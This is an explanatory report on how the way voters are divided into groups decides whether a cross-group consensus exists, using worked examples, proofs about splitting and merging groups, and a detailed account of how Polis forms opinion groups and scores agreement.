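# How the choice of groups decides whether a cross-group consensus exists

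## What it means for every group to agree

A cross-group consensus exists when each of several groups accepts the same proposal, which is a stricter condition than majority support. People who run online consultations, fact-checking schemes and AI models use this condition to find proposals, notes or answers that opposing sides can accept. Whether a set of votes contains such a consensus depends on both the votes and how a person or software has divided the voters into groups.

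Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether it should close its high street to cars on Saturdays. Fifty are tenants, and 40 of them agree. Thirty own their homes, and 27 of them agree. The other 20 keep shops on the street, and only 5 of them agree. In total, 72 residents support the proposal, but if the town requires at least 60 per cent support in every group, it fails because only 25 per cent of shopkeepers agree. If the town instead counts shopkeepers and homeowners together as property owners, 32 of those 50 people agree, which is 64 per cent, and the proposal passes in both groups without anyone changing their vote.

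### Statements, groups and thresholds

In this report, a *statement* is any item that people can accept or reject, such as a proposal, a fact-checking note or an answer from an AI model. A *group* is a set of participants whose votes a system counts together, and a *partition* is a division of all participants into groups that puts each person in exactly one. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, do not require a partition. They allow any collection of groups, so the same person can count once by nationality and again by age or religiosity.

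The *approval rate* of a statement in a group is the share of the group's votes on it that are agreements. Projects measure this slightly differently. Konya and colleagues use the share of people in the group who agree, with a model predicting the missing votes because nobody can vote on everything. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people to rate AI answers on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and averaged them, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of people approved. The *threshold* is the approval rate that a statement must reach in a group to count as acceptable to that group. The *jointly acceptable set* contains the statements that reach the threshold in every group of the partition, and it may be empty.

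To rank statements instead of giving each a yes or no, a system can score each one by its lowest approval rate in any group. Konya and colleagues call this score *max-min agreement*. A statement belongs to the jointly acceptable set exactly when its max-min agreement reaches the threshold. The scores for the town's proposal are as follows.

| Partition | Approval rates | Max-min agreement | At a threshold of 60% |
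|---|---|---|---|
| All residents as one group | 72% | 72% | passes |
| Tenants; property owners | 80%; 64% | 64% | passes |
| Tenants; homeowners; shopkeepers | 80%; 90%; 25% | 25% | fails |

The usual reason for letting 20 shopkeepers block something that 72 residents want is to protect minorities. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the consultation platform Polis, presents the platform's score as a guard against "tyranny of the majority" because one small group united against a comment can keep the comment's score low even if everyone else supports it. Another reason is uneven turnout. When Konya and colleagues brought Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders into one process, they expected more people from some sides than from others and did not want to turn anyone away. Measuring the rate of agreement within each group gives a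 small side the same weight as a large one.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that a single very dissatisfied group can dominate a rule based only on the minimum agreement across groups, and make the selection worse for everyone else. They still use max-min agreement to measure consensus, but when they measure how many people a selection leaves unrepresented, they use the median group instead of the worst one. Under a max-min rule, recognising a set of people as a group therefore gives them something close to a veto.

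### Bridging

Scoring by the least satisfied group is one version of a broader idea that Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call "bridging". They use the word for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides and so makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They treat bridging as a matter of degree and apply the term to social media feeds, consultation platforms and human facilitators. They contrast it with ranking posts by engagement (clicks, comments, shares), which they think tends to reward divisive material.

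Mutual trust is hard to measure post by post, so working systems use a stand-in that Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval, which is support for an item from people who usually disagree with one another. From here on, *bridging* has the narrower sense of ranking items by diverse approval instead of total support. The two rankings can differ greatly, since a majority may come entirely from one side. Diverse approval does not require agreement on the substance, because a reader can find a note useful and still disagree with the person who wrote it.

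According to Konya and colleagues, in 2012 the Australian policy forum YourView became the first site to rank this way. It gave each participant a credibility score, which rose when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue.

The stand-in can fail even when the arithmetic is correct. Ovadya and Thorburn note that puppy videos may win diverse approval without improving political debate. Their more serious example is a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority that some people on the left and some on the right share. A statement expressing it could win approval from both groups, so they suggest that designers may need extra constraints on what a system is allowed to bridge. The result also depends on how people are grouped. If left and right are the only groups, members of the minority are split between them and outvoted in each, but they could block the statement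 if they were counted as a group of their own.

Ovadya and Thorburn also describe a test that needs no groups. It marks an item as polarising if the item's ratings cluster at both extremes. This can show that people are split over an item, but not whether the people who like it usually disagree with each other.

Two bridging systems supply most of the public data. One of them, Polis, is an open-source platform for online consultations where participants submit short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's comments. It sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes and identifies the comments that do well in every group.

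Community Notes is the fact-checking feature of the social network X. Contributors write notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

Developers of AI systems have a similar problem, because one model has to answer people who disagree about what a good answer is. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on human ratings, implicitly assumes that the raters share an objective. A rule that requires support from every side at least makes the disagreement visible. Stray and colleagues add a practical motive. They would rather have one information source that opposing camps all trust than several sources that are each trusted by one camp.

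In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Polis to have about 1,000 American adults propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They then trained a model on the statements that scored best across the two opinion groups the software found. Neither a statement putting the common good above individual preferences or rights nor one putting individual liberty above collective welfare had enough support across the groups to be included. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using contributors' ratings to train the language models that write notes.

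### Three ways to fix the groups

Organisers can **name the groups beforehand** by deciding which division matters and asking people where they belong. Konya and colleagues worked with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and produced joint statements that at least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported. Groups can also be defined by opinion rather than identity. Stray and colleagues asked participants one survey question for each political issue, such as whether abortion should be legal, and used the answers to assign them to sides.

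When the groups are named, anyone can see whose consent the rule requires and can object to the list. But the organisers must know which division matters before voting starts, and they must find out which group each participant belongs to. Hafid and colleagues, who used participants' self-reported political leanings, warn that this kind of bridging needs sensitive attributes and is only as good as those attributes.

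Software can find groups by clustering, without anyone stating an allegiance. It compares how participants voted and groups together people who gave the same answers to most statements. A group has no name until someone reads the statements on which it stands out. Polis works this way, and Ovadya and Thorburn report that it makes between two and five groups.

Clustering can reveal a division that the organisers had not thought of, but it also separates people into groups when there are no gaps in opinion between them. If views shade gradually from one extreme to the other, a program set to find three groups will still return three, and two people with nearly identical votes may be put in different groups. A person has to choose either the number of groups, called *K*, or the rule that sets it.

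Community Notes places raters on a scale instead of sorting them into groups. Its model learns a position for each rater, so that raters who tend to judge notes alike are close together and those who tend to disagree are far apart. This position is called a *latent factor* because no one labelled the scale or told the model what its ends stand for. The forum post *Community Notes by X* describes the resulting scale on X as a spectrum that roughly matches the political left and right, although no one told the algorithm to look for politics.

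Meta's *Community Notes*, a page on the company's similar feature for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, explains the principle with three imaginary viewers of sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes on football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as unhelpful. All three later approve of a new note. Alex and Harshita were expected to agree, so Maria's approval is better evidence that the note will be useful to a wider range of people.

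Such a scale has no borders that divide raters into groups, so there is no list of groups and no approval rate for each. "Every group agrees" then means, more loosely, that support for a note does not depend much on where its raters fall on the scale. The designers still have to choose how many scales the model can learn, a choice that plays roughly the same role in Community Notes as K does in Polis. A disagreement along a scale the model lacks cannot count against a note.

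### Agreement among people, among groups, and among the right groups

A report that "all groups agreed" can answer any of three questions, and the answers are easy to confuse.

Agreement among people is measured by counting individuals. In the town, 72 in 100 residents support the Saturday closure, regardless of how they are grouped.

Whether every group agrees depends on both the votes and how people are divided into groups. With two groups, both agree on the closure; with three, not all of them do, and both results are correct. A group can also count as agreeing when some of its members disagree. For example, 64 per cent of property owners approve of the closure, but the property owners include the 15 shopkeepers who do not.

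Whether the groups were drawn well depends on what the consensus is for, so it cannot be judged from the votes alone. If the town wants to know whether the closure will cause a lasting quarrel with the people whose trade it affects, it should count the shopkeepers separately. If it wants to know whether tenants and owners can agree on the use of streets, two groups may be enough. Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open problem how to tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. A clustering program uses only the votes, and both kinds of divide can appear in them.

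The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, states in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and lists a framework for weighing the alternatives as one of its main goals. *Group Informed Consensus* adds that the Polis score can vary significantly with the groups chosen. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) recomputed the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations from their final votes and got different results from those Polis had reported, but it does not claim that the new numbers are more correct.

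Some groupings are plainly wrong for a given purpose, and data can help expose them. Stray and colleagues compared their participants' positions on 20 American political issues. The strongest pattern was a liberal-conservative axis, but several issues fitted it poorly, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it. Each participant answered for only four issues, so these results are rough. If they are roughly right, liberals and conservatives would each include both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. An answer about the death penalty could then score equally well with both groups even if most opponents of the penalty rejected it.

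## What logic alone says about splitting, merging and adding groups

Whoever the people are and whatever they vote on, splitting a group never adds a statement to the jointly acceptable set, and neither does adding a group. Both results can be proved in a few lines of arithmetic. Moving people from one group to another, however, can either enlarge or shrink the set.

### Why extra groups can only remove statements

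Fix a threshold *t*, and write *A*(*G*) for the set of statements that reach it in group *G*. The jointly acceptable set *J* is the intersection of the groups' own sets. With *K* groups,

*J* = *A*(*G*₁) ∩ *A*(*G*₂) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*G*ₖ).

If another group joins and the existing groups keep their members, the new *J* is the old *J* intersected with one more set. The addition can therefore remove statements from *J* or leave it unchanged, but it cannot add any, however strongly the new group supports them.

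Splitting needs one more step, because it takes away the parent group as well as creating the parts. Take a group of 50 that splits into 30 and 20. If 90 per cent of the 30 and 30 per cent of the 20 approve of a statement, that makes 27 + 6 = 33 approvals, or 66 per cent of the parent. In general, if *a* stands for the approval rate of a statement and *G* splits into *G*₁ and *G*₂,

*a*(*G*) = *w*₁ × *a*(*G*₁) + *w*₂ × *a*(*G*₂),

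where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the parts' shares of the parent's votes on that statement and add up to 1. A weighted average always lies between the numbers it averages. If both parts reach the threshold, the parent must have reached it too, so every statement on the list after the split was on it before. The converse fails: a parent at 66 per cent can contain a part at 30.

Merging groups reverses a split, so it can add consensus statements but never remove any. Repeating the argument for each split extends it to every refinement of the groups. The argument also covers a score that multiplies the groups' approval rates, the idea behind Polis's group-informed consensus. Splitting a group replaces one factor with two, one no higher than the original and the other at most 1, so a split can never raise the score.

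The parts do have to make up the parent exactly, without overlap. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the same weighted average and warn that it does not work for overlapping groups. A small case shows what can go wrong. Three people approve of a statement and four do not. One group consists of the three approvers and two of the opponents, and another consists of the same three approvers and the other two opponents. Approval is 60 per cent in each group, but only 43 per cent among the seven people. With a partition this cannot happen. Merging all the groups gives back the whole population, so anything jointly acceptable at 60 per cent has at least 60 per cent support overall. (If nobody in some group voted on a statement, the group has no approval rate for it, and the organisers need a separate rule for that case.)

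If a partition puts everyone in a single group, the rule is an ordinary majority or supermajority vote. At the other extreme, each person is a group of one, with an approval rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, so the rule requires unanimity. At a 60 per cent threshold, groups of two also require unanimity, because one objector in a pair lowers approval to 50 per cent.

Group size sets how many people it takes to block a statement. If the threshold is 60 per cent in every group, it takes 41 objectors in a single group of 100, 21 in a group of 50, nine in a group of 20 and five in a group of ten. The objectors must all be in the same group, so 40 people spread evenly over two groups of 50 can't block anything. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the proportional veto core, which ties blocking power to the size of a coalition, whoever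 its members are.

### The best score any statement reaches

For a given partition, let *v* be the highest level of agreement that any single statement on the list reaches in every group. A consensus exists exactly when the threshold *t* is at most *v*, because the statement that scores *v* then passes in every group, while a higher threshold makes every statement fail in at least one group.

Splitting a group cannot raise any statement's lowest approval rate, so it cannot raise *v*. Adding statements can only raise *v* or leave it unchanged, so a drafter can create a consensus by adding a better-worded statement.

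Publishing *v* is more informative than publishing a yes or no. "No consensus" could mean that the best statement had 59 per cent support in the group that supported it least, or 17 per cent. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example of the second case, in which two groups of six people vote on five comments. Two of the comments have support in only one group and score zero. The other three each have two supporters, one in each group, so they score one in six, or 17 per cent. A system that must show the three best comments by max-min agreement would choose those three, and ten of the twelve people would see nothing they had approved. Ranking without a threshold always produces a winner, even when *v* is too low for the winner to be called common ground.

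### Four blocs and four statements

Take 100 people in four blocs called P, Q, R and T. They vote on four statements, and the threshold is 60 per cent.

| Approval rate | P (30 people) | Q (20) | R (30) | T (20) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% | 69% |
| S2 | 70% | 70% | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| S3 | 40% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| S4 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 64% |

In what follows, only the grouping changes, not the votes. The next table gives each statement's lowest approval rate under seven partitions, where PQ means that P and Q count as one group.

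| Partition | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Jointly acceptable | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 69% | 66% | 70% | 64% | S1, S2, S3, S4 | 70% |
| PQ; RT | 66% | 62% | 60% | 42% | S1, S2, S3 | 66% |
| P; Q; RT | 30% | 62% | 40% | 42% | S2 | 62% |
| P; Q; R; T | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% | none | 40% |
| PQ; R; T | 60% | 20% | 60% | 30% | S1, S3 | 60% |
| PR; QT | 45% | 45% | 60% | 55% | S3 | 60% |
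| PT; QR | 60% | 50% | 56% | 62% | S1, S4 | 62% |

The first four rows form a chain in which each partition splits a group of the one before. As a single group, the 100 people accept all four statements. Dividing them into PQ and RT removes S4, which has 43 supporters among the 50 people in PQ but only 21 among the 50 in RT. Separating P from Q removes S1, which Q dislikes, and S3, which P dislikes. While the two were combined, each one's support had outweighed the other's opposition. The last statement, S2, fails when T becomes a separate group. The best available score falls from 70 to 66, then 62, then 40 per cent.

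The order of the splits affects the intermediate results. If the organisers start from PQ and RT but separate R from T first, S1 and S3 survive and S2 does not. Two analysts who start with the same two groups and each split a different one can therefore end up with lists that have nothing in common.

The last two rows still have two groups but pair the blocs differently. With P and R together, only S3 passes. With P and T together, S1 and S4 pass. Across the three possible pairings, every statement passes at least once and fails at least once. So a reader who knows only that a consultation had "two opinion groups" knows very little about what those groups could both accept.

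A larger number of groups does not guarantee a shorter list either. PR and QT have one accepted statement in common, while the three groups PQ, R and T have two. This is consistent with the proof, which applies only when one partition splits the groups of the other, because PQ contains people from both PR and QT. Clustering software can easily produce such pairs of partitions. Polis, for instance, runs its clustering for each candidate number of groups, as *It Takes Three to Converse* describes, and the three-group result need not split one of the two groups found at *K* = 2. If a statement drops out when *K* rises from two to three, the cause may be a hidden disagreement inside an old group, or it may be that people from different old groups have been grouped together. To test whether a consensus holds within smaller groups, one should subdivide the existing groups.

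S4 has 64 supporters in 100 but fails when the population is divided into PQ and RT. If nine of its supporters in PQ traded votes with nine people in RT who did not approve, it would pass with 68 per cent in one group and 60 in the other, though its total would still be 64. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) proved that for one undivided population, a fixed approval threshold is the only rule that meets four conditions: it judges each option without regard to the others, treats two options alike if every voter rates them alike, never drops an option because someone newly approves of it, and ignores who cast which vote. Requiring a threshold in every group keeps the first three conditions but gives up the last, which social choice theorists call anonymity.

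Giving it up has a purpose because, as Dong and colleagues themselves note, an approval total cannot show whether objections are mild and scattered or come from a cohesive minority. But it also means that whoever assigns people to groups decides how much each person's objection counts.

The same thing happens with real votes. In an earlier project, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, asked 273 Americans how an AI assistant should handle questions about vaccines when medical opinion is divided. One answer was to give all the available information and refer people to the CDC, the US public health agency. Another was to admit the lack of consensus and cite sources for every viewpoint. Both had 55 per cent agreement overall (with a model filling in missing votes). If the threshold were 50 per cent in every group, the CDC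 answer would pass when participants are grouped by religion, with 55 per cent among both the religious and the non-religious, but fail when they are grouped by age, because only 46 per cent of the youngest group agree. The answer about viewpoints would pass by age, with at least 52 per cent in every group, but fail by religion, with 48 per cent among the non-religious. If the organisers required agreement from all five religious and age groups, neither answer would pass.

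### Where to put newcomers

In the earlier example, PQ and RT jointly accept S1, S2 and S3. Ten more people now arrive, of whom 20 per cent approve of S1, 50 per cent of S2, 40 per cent of S3 and 90 per cent of S4.

If the ten voters form a third group, no statement survives, because the only one they accept is S4, which RT rejects. *v* also drops from 66 to 50 per cent. If the organisers count them inside PQ instead, support there falls to 58 per cent for S1 and 57 per cent for S3, and only S2 survives, with 67 per cent. If they count them inside RT, all three statements survive, although S2 has exactly 60 per cent.

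Neither proof covers the second and third cases, because in both an existing group's membership has changed. Enlarging a group can even add to the list. If thirty people with the same opinions were counted in RT, S4 would rise there from 42 to 60 per cent and join the list.

The choice also changes how easily the newcomers can block a statement. Five objectors are enough if the ten newcomers form a separate group, but it takes 25 objectors if they are part of a group of 60.

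### When every pair can agree but the whole cannot

Each of the six pairs of blocs has at least one statement that both accept. For example, P and T share S1, and Q and T share S3. Three of the four possible trios also share a statement: P, Q and R share S2; P, R and T share S1; and Q, R and T share S3. But no statement is acceptable to all four blocs, so agreement within every pair does not guarantee an overall consensus.

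In 1913, Eduard Helly discovered a theorem that gives conditions under which agreement within every small collection of groups guarantees agreement among all of them. It applies to *convex* sets, which contain every point on the straight line between any two of their points. A group's acceptable options form a convex set if, whenever the group would accept two outcomes, it would also accept any compromise between them. Helly's theorem states that, for a finite collection of more than *d* convex sets in *d*-dimensional space, if every *d* + 1 of the sets have a point in common, then all of them do. Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008), in *Voting in agreeable societies*, applied the theorem to voters and the political positions they approve of.

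When the options lie on a line, *d* is 1 and checking pairs is enough. Suppose one group would accept a street closure of two to six hours, another four to eight, and a third five to ten. Every pair of ranges overlaps, so no group's minimum is above another's maximum. The highest minimum, five hours, therefore cannot exceed the lowest maximum, six hours, and all three groups accept any closure of five to six hours. Berg and colleagues prove the one-dimensional case this way and show that it still holds if only certain points on the line are candidates.

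In two dimensions, checking that every pair of groups can agree is no longer enough to establish a consensus, even if each group's demand is convex. Suppose three groups share a budget of 100, and each rejects any plan that gives it less than 40. The choice is two-dimensional because two groups' shares determine the third's. Any two groups can agree on 50 each and nothing for the other, but all three need 120, so no plan satisfies everyone. If ten groups have convex demands over the same two-dimensional choice, and every three of them can agree on a plan, Helly's theorem guarantees that some plan is acceptable to all ten.

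In the budget example, the groups conflict because money given to one is unavailable to the others. Berg and colleagues show that, for any number of issues, if every two voters share an acceptable outcome then all voters do, provided each voter's acceptable set is a box, meaning a separate range on each issue with no trade-offs between them. A mediator who can settle the issues independently may therefore learn a good deal from bilateral talks, but if the issues share one budget, agreement between every pair proves little about whether all the groups can agree.

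In more than one dimension, the theorem guarantees a common point somewhere in the space of possible options, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite list of comments put to a vote will include a statement at that point, because nobody may have written one.

A group's acceptable set need not be convex even when each member's is. In a group of ten, for example, four people might accept only a two-hour closure, four only a six-hour closure, and two any length from two to six hours. At a 60 per cent threshold, the group accepts two hours and six hours but not four, which only 20 per cent of its members accept. Even the one-dimensional result can fail for groups like this.

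Weaker conditions can still guarantee partial agreement. On a line, if at least two of any three voters can agree on a candidate, then at least half of all voters approve of the same candidate. Berg and colleagues illustrate this with 14 restaurants along a boulevard, where each resident eats only at the five nearest to home. Any three residents make 15 choices among 14 restaurants, so two of them must share one, and therefore at least half of all residents eat at the same place. The result also holds for groups, as long as each group's acceptable options form an unbroken range. However, it guarantees only that at least half the groups agree, which is not enough for a rule that requires every group.

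### Small groups fail by chance

So far the approval rates have been exact. In practice they are estimated from a limited number of votes, and small groups give noisier rates than large ones. A rule based on the lowest rate therefore tends to select a group whose measured rate is low partly by chance.

Suppose 70 per cent of the wider population supports a statement, and support is the same in every group. If fifty people chosen at random vote as one group, they reach 60 per cent, or 30 approvals, about 95 times in 100. If the same fifty are divided into five groups of ten, each group needs six approvals and gets them with a probability of about 0.85. The probability that all five groups succeed is 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent. The following table adds the case of two groups and gives results for a statement whose true support is only 50 per cent.

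| Grouping of the fifty voters | Chance of passing if true support is 70% | Chance of passing if true support is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 50 | about 95% | about 10% |
| Two groups of 25 | about 81% | about 5% |
| Five groups of 10 | about 44% | under 1% |

With small groups, the rule therefore seldom passes a statement that half the population rejects, but it often rejects one that every group really supports. With five groups of ten and 70 per cent support everywhere, the lowest observed rate averages about 53 per cent. A reader seeing that figure would probably conclude that one group was lukewarm. Larger samples remove most of the problem, since five groups of 100 would all pass about 94 per cent of the time.

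The same effect appears in machine learning when researchers judge image classifiers by their accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) notes that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows, even if all the groups are equally hard, and that small groups lower it further. (Its formula for the size of the fall is approximate and overstates the fall when there are few groups.) It proposes choosing between models by their average accuracy on the three worst groups rather than the worst alone. With 64 groups, this selected models with better worst-group accuracy on five of the six image collections compared. It is uncertain whether this would help with votes, and the drawback is that a single objecting group would no longer have a veto.

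In their work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues worried about requiring agreement across many segments by age, gender, religiosity and so on. A statement that bridged the main divide might fail because their model wrongly predicted low agreement in one small segment. They kept the max-min test but also ran the Community Notes method, and passed on every statement that either selected. Using both can keep statements that a wrong prediction would otherwise exclude, but it also meant that some statements went forward without passing in every segment. This was tolerable because the participants voted again on the final wording.

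Crossing attributes quickly shrinks the groups. In the American vaccine dialogue, three age groups, two religious categories and two genders would give twelve combinations for 273 people, or fewer than 23 people in each on average. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat finer groups as informative only when each has enough respondents to support an estimate.

When a statement fails after a split, the split may have uncovered a real disagreement or only produced smaller samples. To tell which, an analyst can divide the same people at random, many times, into groups of the same sizes as the real ones and count how often the statement fails. If it fails nearly as often as it does with the real groups, the real division has not revealed much.

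### Gerrymandering

If a statement must pass in every group, splitting groups can help only someone who wants to block it, and merging them can help only someone who wants it to pass. If it needs to pass only in more than half the groups, a split can also help it pass. With the groups PR and QT, S1 has 85 per cent approval in PR and 45 per cent in QT, so it passes in only one of the two groups and fails. If PR is split into P and R, which both like S1, it passes in two groups out of three. The split turns one supportive group into two, much as a party can draw district boundaries to win more seats with the same voters.

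Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, proved that no reasonable rule for combining individual rankings of several options into one social ranking gives the same result under every partition. Mori's condition, *representative consistency*, requires that combining everybody's rankings at once give the same outcome as combining them within each block of people, giving every member that block's ranking, and then combining the results. This must hold however the blocks are drawn. No rule meets this condition while also ranking one option above another whenever everyone strictly does, treating all people alike and treating all options alike. For ordinary rankings, with ties allowed, the theorem requires at least four options and a countably infinite pool of potential voters, of whom any finite number may take part. A second version, for expected-utility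 preferences, which rank lotteries over the options as well as the options themselves, requires at least three options. Neither version covers a rule that lets groups veto statements, because such a rule returns a set of acceptable statements rather than a ranking for a group or for society. Some veto rules do give the same result under every partition. Mori describes one for two options that keeps the status quo if even one person strictly prefers it, whichever block that person is in, though this rule favours one option over the other. The four blocs, rather than the theorem, prove that regrouping can change the result of a rule that requires 60 per cent support in every group.

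## How Polis forms its groups and scores agreement

Polis turns votes into a two-dimensional map of participants, divides the map into two to five groups, and scores each statement by multiplying its approval rates in those groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). It recalculates the groups as new votes arrive. Each step discards some information, so a disagreement can disappear before the software compares any groups.

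### From votes to a map

The software starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so many cells are empty. The software fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote. If 30 people agree with a statement, 10 disagree and 10 pass, the average is (30 − 10) ÷ 50 = 0.4, so everyone who has not voted on it gets 0.4.

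According to *It Takes Three to Converse*, the software excludes statements that the organisers have rejected from this calculation by setting them to zero. It does the same with "meta-statements", which ask about the participants themselves (whether they own a cat, for example). If the organisers reject every statement on a subject, people's differences over it cannot affect the groups.

The software then draws the map by principal component analysis. The first axis is the direction along which participants' votes differ most. The second axis, at right angles to the first, captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Each statement has a weight on each axis. To place a person on an axis, the software subtracts each statement's average vote from the person's vote, multiplies the result by the statement's weight on that axis, and adds up the products. A filled-in vote equals the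 average, so it adds nothing.

People who have voted on few statements therefore land near the centre, whatever their views. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's coordinates by √(*C* ÷ *C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ the number the person has voted on. With 98 statements and seven votes, the factor is √14, or about 3.7. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". Early in a conversation, it can place people too far from the centre, because Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements first.

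Polis does not assign people who cast fewer than seven votes to a group, although *It Takes Three to Converse* notes exceptions for those who have answered every statement and for very small conversations. According to *Deep analysis of Python-Clojure discrepancies and fix plan*, a 2026 document from Polis's code repository, Polis applies this filter after it builds the map. The votes of people it filters out therefore help set the map's axes but don't count toward any group's approval rate. When Taiwan used Polis to discuss the regulation of Uber, close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after moderation and the seven-vote filter.

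In that consultation, the first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22 per cent of the variance in the votes. The second, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2 per cent. The two axes therefore left out more than 70 per cent of the variance. Much of it may have been individual quirks rather than organised disagreement, but a two-axis map cannot show whether it was.

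The two axes can miss a real division. Suppose a town's residents vote on ten statements about cars, eight about rents and three about dogs in the park. Each resident gives the same answer to every statement on a subject, and views on one subject are unrelated to views on another. Residents split evenly over cars and rents, but three-quarters approve of the dog statements and the rest disapprove. With votes of +1 and −1, each evenly divided statement has a variance of 1, and each dog statement has a variance of 0.75. The total variance is therefore 10 for cars, 8 for rents and 2.25 for dogs, so the two axes capture the divisions over cars and rents but not the one over dogs.

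On this map, two people who agree about cars and rents occupy the same point even if they disagree about dogs, so no value of *K* can separate them. Every group will show about 75 per cent approval for the dog statements, which will look like a consensus across groups, although the same quarter of the town objects to all of them. If residents had written 12 statements about dogs instead of three, dogs would account for a variance of 9 and replace rents as the second axis. The number of statements people write about a subject therefore helps determine whether those who disagree about it can end up in different groups.

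An organiser who suspects such a division can look for it directly. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that people's answers to a few hand-picked statements could define the groups instead of an algorithm.

### From the map to groups

The software first sorts participants into up to 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data it must send when the display changes. It then merges these into the final groups, so people who share a small cluster stay together. The largest consultation in *It Takes Three to Converse*, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants, or about 335 per small cluster. Since members of a small cluster have similar positions on the map, this step probably hides less than the projection does.

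Both rounds use *k-means*, which starts with *K* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, warns that k-means assumes round clusters of similar size and can absorb a small, dense cluster into a large one. A small but united minority can therefore lose its separate group even when it is visible on the map. The Computational Democracy Project concedes that k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret.

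K-means cannot choose *K* itself, so Polis runs the second round for each value from 2 to 5 and compares the results by their *silhouette coefficient*. For a point *i*, the coefficient is

*s*ᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) ÷ max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is the point's average distance to the other points in its own group and *b*ᵢ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the point sits well inside a separate group, and a value near 0 means that it lies on a border. A negative value means that it is closer to another group than to its own. The software averages the coefficient over all points and chooses the *K* with the highest average.

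Suppose six points are evenly spaced along a line, at positions 1 to 6, so that opinion changes gradually from one end to the other. With two groups of three, the point at 1 has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 4, which gives a score of 0.63. The point at 3 has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2, which gives 0.25. The average over all six points is 0.51. Three groups of two average 0.42, so the two-group split is chosen. Its border falls between positions 3 and 4, which are no further apart than any other neighbours.

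The method could not have chosen a single group, because with *K* = 1 there is no other group from which to calculate *b*, and the silhouette coefficient is undefined without it. The coefficient can be used to compare a split into two groups with a split into three, but not to test whether the participants form separate groups at all.

Small conversations have a tighter upper limit. *It Takes Three to Converse* takes it from the source code:

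largest *K* = min(5, 2 + ⌊*n* ÷ 12⌋).

Here *n* is the number of small clusters, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a small conversation, *n* is roughly the number of participants who passed the seven-vote filter. Polis can return only two groups when *n* is below 12, up to three from 12, up to four from 24 and up to five from 36. If ten people fall into three distinct camps, at least two of those camps must therefore share a group. The same is true of any conversation with more than five camps, however many people take part.

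### How earlier votes affect the groups

The best *K* can change from one update to the next, especially early on. To keep the display steady, Polis adopts a new value only after it has been the best at least four times in a row. If the best values in successive updates are 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the updates then stop, Polis reports two groups even though three is the best value for the latest votes.

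Each update also starts with the map axes, cluster centres and count towards a new *K* from the previous update. This speeds up the calculation, but k-means can produce different groups from different starting centres.

Suppose the map places the four blocs from the earlier example at the corners of a rectangle three units wide and two high, with P above Q on the left and R above T on the right. If one centre starts on the left and the other on the right, k-means returns the groups PQ and RT. If earlier votes had instead left the centres at the midpoints of the top and bottom edges, P and R would each be 1.5 units from the top centre and 2.5 from the bottom one, and Q and T the reverse. K-means would then keep PR and QT, although PQ and RT are the tighter groups, and there would be one jointly acceptable statement instead of three.

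*It Takes Three to Converse* found that nobody can reproduce the reported groups from the exported data, because the data contain only the final state. Random starting values are not the main problem, since six different random starts for the map, tried across 180 conversations, gave identical groupings in 97.8 per cent of cases.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The basic method has not changed since 2021. *Deep analysis of Python-Clojure discrepancies and fix plan* lists the same defaults (two dimensions, 100 small clusters, a maximum of five groups, and four consecutive wins) and names the older version of the software, written in Clojure, as the correct reference. The developers are also building a Python version, which lacked the rule of four consecutive wins when they wrote the document. Without that rule, the number of groups can change at any update.

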